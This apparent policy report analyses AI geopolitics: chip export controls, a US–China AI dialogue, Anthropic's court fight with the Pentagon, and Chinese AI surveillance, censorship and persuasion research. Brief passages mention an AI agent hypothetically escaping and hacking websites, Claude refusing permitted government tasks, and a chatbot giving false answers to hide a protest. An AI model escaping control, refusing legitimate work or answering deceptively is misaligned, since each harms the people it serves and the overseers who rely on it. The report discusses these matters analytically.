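The chip shortage affects Chinese developers. In December 2025, American senators quoted DeepSeek as calling its lack of advanced chips its "single biggest impediment", according to IANS's *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025). *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that several Chinese laboratories now release models a year or more apart instead of every six months.

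But the shortage has not produced a lead of anywhere near three years. The AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leading ones fell while the controls were in force. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, and Chinese companies were renting chips abroad for much of that time, so the new rule is a better test of the policy. IFP expected remote access to provide about half of the growth in China's computing power in 2027. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make a considerable difference. The rule could also start a rush to smuggle chips out of Malaysia before the February deadline.

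### The case against the controls

Huang argues that restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, and that the United States gains influence when the world builds AI on American technology. He also says, in The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*, that cheap electricity lets Chinese companies make do with less efficient chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies worked harder on their own chips after the 2022 ban. Some American officials came to think that selling older chips might slow this effort. Huawei has since announced that its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters of a year ahead of schedule.

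Amodei replies that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells, so sales only help it in the meantime. China's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 supports him, because American sales can't keep those companies dependent for long if their government turns down chips they want. China also started far behind. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* cites an estimate of 200,000 Huawei AI processors for 2025, against over 14 million that American companies planned to deploy. The Huawei figure assumed no growth in production. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

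Amodei expects chip export controls to delay China by a few years at most, because it will eventually make its own chips. He wants democracies to spend some of that time building powerful AI more carefully. But nothing obliges them to, and competing companies may instead use a lead over China to build it faster.

Amodei's longer-term plan is a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate safety testing, defend one another with AI and reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met the same standards. He considers two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Shared controls would work better than American ones alone, because a buyer could not simply turn to another supplier. But the United States has just imposed licences on Brazil and four Southeast Asian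 countries, which may make them less eager to join.

Amodei's plan for democracies to achieve "predominance" in powerful AI and use it to contain autocracies has a more serious problem. If a three-year lead would be decisive, the Chinese government has every reason to race, steal or sabotage to prevent one. Chip controls are therefore easier to justify as a way to prevent a Chinese lead than as a way to secure an overwhelming American one.

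### The US–China dialogue

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the first meeting was due by November. The United States chose the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China said only that it "respects" the wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

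In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, specialists suggest that one government could use the channel to warn the other that an AI agent had escaped and was breaking into foreign websites, or had accidentally shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

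A warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, because after the Hugging Face intrusion it would be easy to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had a similar purpose and was useful even though neither side gave up any weapons. But a warning only helps if the other side believes it, and a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also claim it was an accident.

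US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He announced no limits on what either country may build. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that the September agreement may already be about as much as current relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

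## Limits on military and police use in a democracy: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Chip controls and nuclear deterrence protect a country from foreign governments, but its citizens may also need protection from their own government, which could use AI to watch them or to replace soldiers who would refuse an unlawful order. In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit such uses by contract, refusing to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, and two courts have since reached opposite results.

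### How the talks failed

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the talks and sets out the undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

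In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause to that effect. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

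Anthropic defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It defended its limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

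At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing that they were "very close".

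### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
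| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Result | Permanent block | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivery. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had become hostile in the press. Lin ruled that acting on this distrust was retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first.

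The Washington judges applied a broader definition. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026), the majority read the statute's words "otherwise manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The judges still thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed.

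*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority relied on evidence that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, and that Claude had sometimes refused government tasks. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic later fixed these problems.

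The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, since the two laws are worded differently. But it rejected the claim of retaliation that Lin accepted, so the courts disagree about motive. Lin's reading fits the evidence better. An official who feared sabotage by Anthropic would probably not have tried to sign a contract with the company two days after writing the memo, and the government later discussed using Mythos for sensitive work.

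The majority is right that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models, but its reasoning could apply to every large AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argues similarly in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

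On 18 November, the government asked the full D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's petition for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The legal writer Morse expects the court to grant the petition, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample, however, and the petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

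For now, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies can still use it. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon expected to have all classified work off Claude by October.

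Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford this loss better than most suppliers because it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company facing the same threat would probably have given in.

### The case for the Pentagon

Voters cannot remove the head of a software company the way they can remove a government that misuses its army. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche made this argument in April, when he said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, 2026).

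Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but in practice an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. Thayer (2026), speaking for a think tank close to Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

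Officials also say the limits are unnecessary. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that the department does not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that is true, Anthropic's limits would protect no one while giving a private company a veto.

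Michael has since described the limits as much wider, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to the partisan site Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Banning both would seriously handicap an army. But Lin's account of the undisputed facts includes only two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop. The Pentagon also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war.

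### The case for Anthropic

Normally a supplier may refuse to sell, and a customer who dislikes the terms may buy elsewhere. When Lin first blocked the designation in March, she wrote that a Pentagon with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The need for elected officials to control the army is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it does not justify telling every military contractor to boycott Anthropic.

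Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, because current models are not reliable enough. A manufacturer that knows its component fails under certain conditions should say so, and Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. Better models might one day be reliable enough, and the objection would then no longer apply.

The objection to surveillance is more political, because it concerns what a government should be allowed to do even with a model that works perfectly. A company has less authority to settle that question. But Parnell is wrong in at least one important respect that the law already settles it, because the government can buy a lot of information that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

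### Data the government can buy

Suppose a weather app records the location of a woman's phone every few minutes and sells the records to a data broker, a company that collects and resells personal data. The police would generally need a warrant to get a similar history from her phone company, because the Supreme Court decided in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that obtaining such records is a search. US agencies have argued that they can buy such data from a broker without a warrant because they aren't forcing anyone to hand it over.

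The records need not include her name. The place where the phone is kept overnight is probably her home, and public property records may show who lives there. An AI system could then work through a year of her movements. Weekly visits to a church suggest her religion, and repeated visits to a cancer clinic suggest an illness. An afternoon on the route of a march suggests her politics. If her phone and a journalist's are often in the same café, she may be the source of a leak. Some of these guesses would be wrong, for instance if she drives a sick friend to the clinic, but an official might act on them anyway.

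A human analyst could do all this too, so the law has always left individuals exposed, but the amount of work protected most people. If studying one person took two hours, covering the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would take 270,000 analysts a full year. If an AI system could do the same work for ten cents a person, the total would be $27 million. The two hours and the ten cents are assumptions, but even a much smaller fall in labour cost would make such a search affordable for a government.

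Each purchase in this example could be lawful, so a contract that allows "all lawful uses" could allow the whole search. The Pentagon says it has no interest in mass surveillance, which may be true, but a later administration could conduct it under the same contract.

### Contract limits as a safeguard

Anthropic's two limits would have been hard to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Lin's order describes them as purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. A monitor in Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security work, scores how risky each request looks, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The company would probably learn of a violation only if somebody inside the government told it.

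A contract limit can still be useful. An official who objects to an order can cite it, and the supplier can sue or end the contract if it learns of a violation. A government that would ignore the law would probably ignore the contract too, so the limit works best against careless use by officials who mostly follow rules.

Limits built into the model would be stronger, because a model trained to refuse would do so even when no one was monitoring its use. But the Washington ruling treats a supplier's ability to build in such refusals as a reason to ban that supplier. If the ruling stands, companies that want Pentagon contracts have an incentive to rely instead on promises they cannot check.

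The other weakness is competition. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and his January order also applied to Google and xAI. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He said the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy. A few days later, OpenAI announced an amendment prohibiting intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

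On paper, that amendment addresses the broker example, and it suggests that the Pentagon objected less to some limits than to Anthropic's way of insisting on them. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the original deal's "safety layer", OpenAI's technical protections, "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, so this is weak evidence about how well the protections work. The episode shows that one supplier's refusal can achieve little when others sell similar models. A limit that Congress wrote into law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

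### Amodei's four proposals

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei suggests four such limits as ideas to consider. The draft legislation that Anthropic released with the essay deals with testing models instead.

The first is to make autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that direct them, answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers instead of following every order. A judge or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority. This could stop a president from sending drones against a crowd after a court had forbidden it. But an enemy who got hold of the switch could disable an army, and a weapon that judges the law for itself might refuse a lawful order in battle. Blanche's view of military authority also leaves little room for a judge to hold such a switch. The current American rule is the Pentagon's directive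 on human judgement, which the department can rewrite.

The off switch is more promising than the training because people can test whether a switch works, while nobody yet knows how to prove that a model will recognise an unlawful order it has never seen. Limiting the switch to weapons inside the United States would also remove most of the military objection.

Amodei's second proposal is to ban fully autonomous weapons at home altogether, including for the police. He accepts that a country may need them against a foreign army but sees no justification for using them against Americans. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already restricts the use of federal troops for law enforcement, but it has exceptions, such as for insurrections, and does not cover local police. A police force might reasonably object that it needs automatic interceptors to protect a stadium from a hostile drone. A narrower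 ban on weapons that target people, like the one the Red Cross proposes for war, would allow these interceptors. This second proposal is the easiest of the four to adopt now, because few police forces would have to give up anything they already use.

The third is to close the broker gap, so that agencies could no longer buy Americans' data for bulk analysis. In the example, the police would then need a warrant for the woman's movements wherever the records came from. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would do this, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. The Biden administration opposed the bill because it would have denied American agencies data that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. Since the government can arrest people based on what it finds, that objection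 is a good reason to restrict what brokers may sell to anyone, rather than to exempt the government. In June 2026 Amodei still described the gap as part of current law.

Amodei's last proposal would give people facing government action, such as a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation, access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Suppose a tax office used AI to examine ten years of a shopkeeper's accounts and produced 400 objections overnight. She could not afford an accountant to answer them all, and might pay a penalty she didn't owe. With an equally good model, she could check every objection. Amodei suggests making this access a right under administrative law, due process or the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees a lawyer only in criminal prosecutions.

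Someone would have to pay for this access, and the strongest models, such as Mythos, are the hardest to share. But the proposal covers only the AI that the government uses in the particular case, so a tax office could comply by using a model that is also available to the public. Even with equal models, the government would have an advantage over the shopkeeper, because only the government can demand documents.

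## Surveillance and propaganda: China's use of AI

Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court over the limits the company wanted on surveillance. A Chinese company has no comparable protection, because the Communist Party controls the police, prosecutors and courts, and the law requires online platforms to censor their users. The AI that Chinese officials use today is mostly far less capable than expert-level digital labour. But the state already collects much more information than its officials can read, and expert-level digital labour would be able to read it at low cost.

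### Policing and the courts

*The party's AI*, by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), gives the most detailed account of these systems. ASPI is a think tank that the Australian government founded. The report draws on tenders, company filings, job advertisements and state media, which are good evidence of what officials wanted or boasted about, but weaker evidence of how well the systems work.

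Chinese police have used AI to recognise faces since the 2010s. In 2022, during protests against Covid-19 lockdowns, officers traced even protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to the police, and warned them at home not to protest again. Many cities now feed their cameras, sensors and records into a "city brain", a control system that handles rubbish collection and parking as well as public order. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district reportedly had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. According to the police ministry's own newspaper, Hangzhou's city brain matched a man on the street to a known fugitive in 2020, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

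Language models are a newer addition. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its city brain had begun using DeepSeek's R1 model to process data, and many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Ryan and colleagues think these uses are still at an early stage. RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (November 2026), based on the Chinese security services' professional journals, describes adoption as uneven. The Ministry of Public Security has the most extensive systems, including profiles of the whole population, while other agencies have narrower tools.

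Plans and sales claims go much further. A 2023 tender from a town in Pudong asked for software that would raise an alarm when a crowd gathered, but did not specify which crowds. China Media Project's *Chinese surveillance gets the AI treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that warns police as an incident begins and learns from the ones it misses, and reports similar proposals from institutions across the country. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a police trade fair in Beijing advertised cameras that measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A patent or a sales pitch doesn't show that anyone has a working system, and the claim that a camera can read motives needs much stronger evidence than the manufacturer's word.

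The best-documented AI system in China's courts is Shanghai's 206 System, which the company iFlyTek built and the city launched in 2019. It checks evidence, assesses how dangerous a suspect is, and combines files from police, prosecutors and judges. Two academics who gained inside access found that it weighed more than 50 variables in decisions on arrest and bail, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but not how the system had reached it.

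Shanghai's prosecutors also have a newer system based on language models. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and get approval. A human still decides, but has a reason to follow the recommendation. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so AI did not create the bias against defendants. But it could make that bias harder to challenge, because defence lawyers never see the system's calculations and so can't question them.

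### Whether surveillance reduces unrest

The best evidence on this comes from an earlier generation of AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues compared almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with more than 9,000 incidents of unrest from a database of news reports. Local governments bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

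The economists used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest, because weather affects whether people go out to protest but is unrelated to police budgets. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The companies with police contracts also went on to develop more software, for both private customers and the state.

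The study's data can't distinguish fewer protests from fewer reported protests, and a local government that buys more surveillance may also be better at keeping protests out of the news. The study also ends before Chinese police began using language models. ASPI and RAND have since described what officials bought and what they expect from it, but neither measured whether it reduces unrest.

### Censorship and minority languages

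AI now does much of China's online censorship. It scans posts, pictures and video, deletes what is clearly forbidden within seconds and passes doubtful cases to people. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance developed such tools for their own platforms and sell them to smaller companies, which the law also requires to censor their users. This requirement has in effect created a market in which companies compete to make censorship cheaper.

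People still make the political judgements. Ryan and colleagues studied 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers, who deal with satire, coded speech and topics that have only just become sensitive. The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840). Many of the advertisements also asked reviewers to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could correct them. Expert-level AI would probably replace most of these reviewers, because understanding political satire is mental work that can be done at a computer.

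Chatbots can also censor by answering falsely, which is harder to notice than deleting a post because a confident wrong answer gives no sign that anything has been hidden. ASPI's researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest against human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs. According to Inter Press Service, the model described people holding signs with "incorrect statements".

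Minority languages are a gap in China's surveillance system. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few for companies to train good models in their languages, so the state funds the work instead. A national laboratory founded in Beijing in 2023 develops models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Its stated aim is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform", which would also cover speakers of these languages in neighbouring countries. ASPI found that some of this technology was already being tested, but this does not show that the platform works.

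The gap was still open in November 2026, according to *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, a prize-winning student essay by Lopez. The law, which took effect that summer, forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. The Chinese models Lopez tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. The test was small and covered only public models, and the police may have better ones.

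### What the banned accounts reveal

AI developers can see what officials type into their models, which tenders don't show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, including one that belonged to an intelligence office for religious affairs in China. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that this single office produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant, where there had previously been "many teams of analysts".

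In another Chinese case, Claude scored social media posts by political sensitivity and picked out people for what the operators called "control", according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. According to Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), the targets of the China-linked operations included Catholic cardinals across Asia, the Tibetan government in exile, followers of the banned Falun Gong movement and people who organise commemorations of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. The operators gathered birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings.

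Anthropic is the only source for these cases, and it chose the most notable ones. Still, the religious affairs office is the clearest example so far of AI replacing analysts in political surveillance. Anthropic found no surveillance cases involving its stronger Fable or Mythos models, so the office did this with ordinary Claude models. The number of investigations doesn't show how good they were, though an office that has to meet a quota may not care about quality.

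### The cost of reading everything

*smart policing with chinese characters*, from netaskari, a newsletter on Chinese police technology, points out that police can collect information without being able to process it efficiently. China's provincial police bureaus are notoriously fragmented, and much of what they collect sits in separate databases. Amodei fears that powerful AI could make sense of all this information and even list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly.

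A rough calculation shows what the reading alone would cost. It rests on these assumptions:

- China has 1.4 billion people, each of whom writes 1,000 words and speaks 15,000 words a day.
- Each word takes 1.5 tokens.
- A cheap model reads a million tokens for $0.28, which DeepSeek charged for its V3.2 model in late 2025. A leading model costs $5, Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 4.5 at that time.
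- A human censor reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, never takes a day off and earns $630 a month, the middle of ASPI's range.

| Cost of reading for a year | Written words only | Written and spoken words |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $215 million | $3.4 billion |
| Leading model | $3.8 billion | $61 billion |
| Human censors | $88 billion (12 million people) | $1.4 trillion (187 million people) |

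With the cheap model, reading everything costs about $2.45 per person a year. Writing a 100-token note on each person every day would add about $21 million a year in total, at DeepSeek's price of $0.42 per million tokens written. A large government could afford the $3.4 billion a year for reading, though no government could employ 187 million censors. The actual cost would depend on whether the state had enough chips, which export controls make scarcer, and a state that ran its own models might pay less than the commercial rate.

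The state would also have to pay to collect the words. Written messages on Chinese platforms are already stored as text on company servers, so collecting them would cost little. To collect speech, the state would have to place a microphone near every speaker or take over every phone, and then transcribe the audio. If transcription cost five cents per hour of speech, and people spoke 150 words a minute, it would cost about $43 billion a year, more than twelve times as much as having the cheap model read the transcripts. On these figures, the state can already afford to read everyone's messages, but listening to every conversation would still be expensive.

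Reading is also useful only if someone acts on the results. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of China's population, the police would have 14 million innocent people to investigate. Better models would make fewer mistakes and could rank the cases, but officers would still have to follow them up in person.

### AI persuasion in experiments

A government can also use AI to change what people believe. The strongest evidence that AI can persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute that first appeared in June. Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

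In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The canvassers, the debaters and the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament competed for prizes of up to £1,000, while members of the public could earn a bonus of £10. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had paid time to prepare.

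| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Debaters who then trained against the AI still trailed it by 4.1 points. The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

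AI seems to persuade people better than trained debaters mainly because it writes more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead disappeared. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims without these limits and about 12 with them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which is useful to a propagandist.

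The effect mostly wore off. In September, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on donations when participants were given a new chance to donate.

There are other reasons to doubt that the results carry over to lasting belief. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention, whereas people can close a propaganda app. They were talking to a stranger, and many people trust friends more. They also lived in a country where they could hear the other side afterwards.

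A Chinese citizen would hear much less of opposing views, and a state chatbot could repeat its message every day. Amodei thinks an AI that had learned about people over years could "essentially" brainwash many of them, perhaps most. The experiments neither support nor refute this, because they didn't involve repeated persuasion over months. For now, censorship is probably more dependable for a government, since it doesn't require persuading anyone.

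Persuasive AI can also work against a government. China's Ministry of State Security warns that cheap, mass-produced text that sounds human could threaten the Party's rule, according to *2026*, a post on Cowhig's translation blog (Cowhig, 2026). That fear gives the Party another reason to control which models its citizens can use.

### Whether such a regime could still fall

Amodei worries that the world could divide into autocratic blocs, each with its own powerful AI. Even if none could conquer the others, each could repress its own people and would be "very difficult to overthrow", because the people would have no powerful AI. An uprising depends on discontented people finding one another before the police find them, and an AI that reads everyone's messages could identify the first organisers before they recruit many others.

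One reply is that surveillance produces bad data, because people who know the state is reading will say what it wants to hear, so the state learns less as it watches more. According to a study by the legal scholar Lin Jianxing, summarised in IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns*, poor data and badly designed models also produce wrong assessments. The study notes that only a limited number of Chinese cities score their residents' behaviour, contrary to the popular image of a single national score.

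Surveillance errors hurt the people they affect more than they hurt the regime. In Xinjiang, early versions of the police software wrongly classified some people as high risk, and officers had orders to follow it anyway. People who are too frightened to speak are also easier to rule, even if the government no longer knows what they think. But if people hide their anger, officials may not notice how widespread it is, and they could be caught off guard when a small protest spreads quickly once others see that they aren't alone.

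Another reply is that officials lie to their superiors. RAND finds that local officials still have strong incentives to manipulate data. A mayor may lose a promotion if his city looks restless, so he reports calm, and a model trained on his reports will predict calm. Autocracies have had this problem for centuries, but better AI would weaken this reply more than any other. RAND describes the new platforms as a way for the central government to see more without reorganising its police, and a system that reads citizens' messages directly doesn't depend on the mayor's report. The drawback is that a central system can fail all at once. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what he claimed were Shanghai police records on a billion people.

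China's economy grew for decades under heavy censorship, which suggests that the need for growth only weakly limits state control. *AI-tocracy* also found that the firms with police contracts became more likely to export. The opposing argument is that growth needs open exchange, and that total surveillance would drive away scientists, investors and foreign customers. A state that punished every private doubt might do more economic damage, but so far China has not had to choose between control and growth.

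All three replies concern popular uprisings, but most dictators fall in other ways. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. AI could watch insiders too, and RAND describes Chinese platforms used to look for corrupt officials. But the people who run such a system are insiders themselves, so they would also need to be watched. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Amodei's, that AI probably makes it harder for citizens to organise against a government. Its effect on rivals within the government is much less certain.

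### Defences

**Encryption.** With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the company's server holds no readable copy. This makes messages more expensive to collect, but no more expensive to read once collected. If breaking into a phone cost $100, doing so for 1.4 billion people would cost $140 billion, about 40 times as much as having the cheap model read all their words. AI that is good at hacking would lower that cost. Encryption also gives little protection inside China, where the authorities block Signal and WhatsApp and most people use WeChat, which isn't end-to-end encrypted. It is more useful to Tibetans and Uyghurs abroad, although it can't hide what they post publicly.

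**Export limits.** In 2019 the United States restricted American exports to iFlyTek and to the camera maker Hikvision. Even so, 89 Chinese courts and other judicial bodies were using iFlyTek's language model by October 2024. Limits on Western surveillance tools can still stop Western companies from helping other repressive governments. But governments that can't buy from Europe can buy from China, which ASPI calls the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology.

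**Bans by developers.** Closing an account takes away a good model and can expose a secret operation, but it doesn't necessarily stop the surveillance. In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile phone companies and compiles files on people. The system apparently also ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. Chinese officials can likewise turn to DeepSeek. Bans work best when the developer notices the misuse before the customer has used the model to build a system that can run without it.

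**An international norm.** Amodei wants a taboo against the worst uses of AI and would treat some large-scale surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site, argues that the usual definition of AI safety should include protection from abuse by governments. Chinese policy already uses the term but defines safe AI largely as AI that protects political stability, so China and a democracy could sign the same commitment to AI safety and mean opposite things by it. A norm is more likely to influence countries that are still deciding whether to buy a city brain. Democracies could also defend the norm more easily if they stopped buying their own citizens' data without a warrant.

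## How a small group could use AI to seize power: the Forethought report

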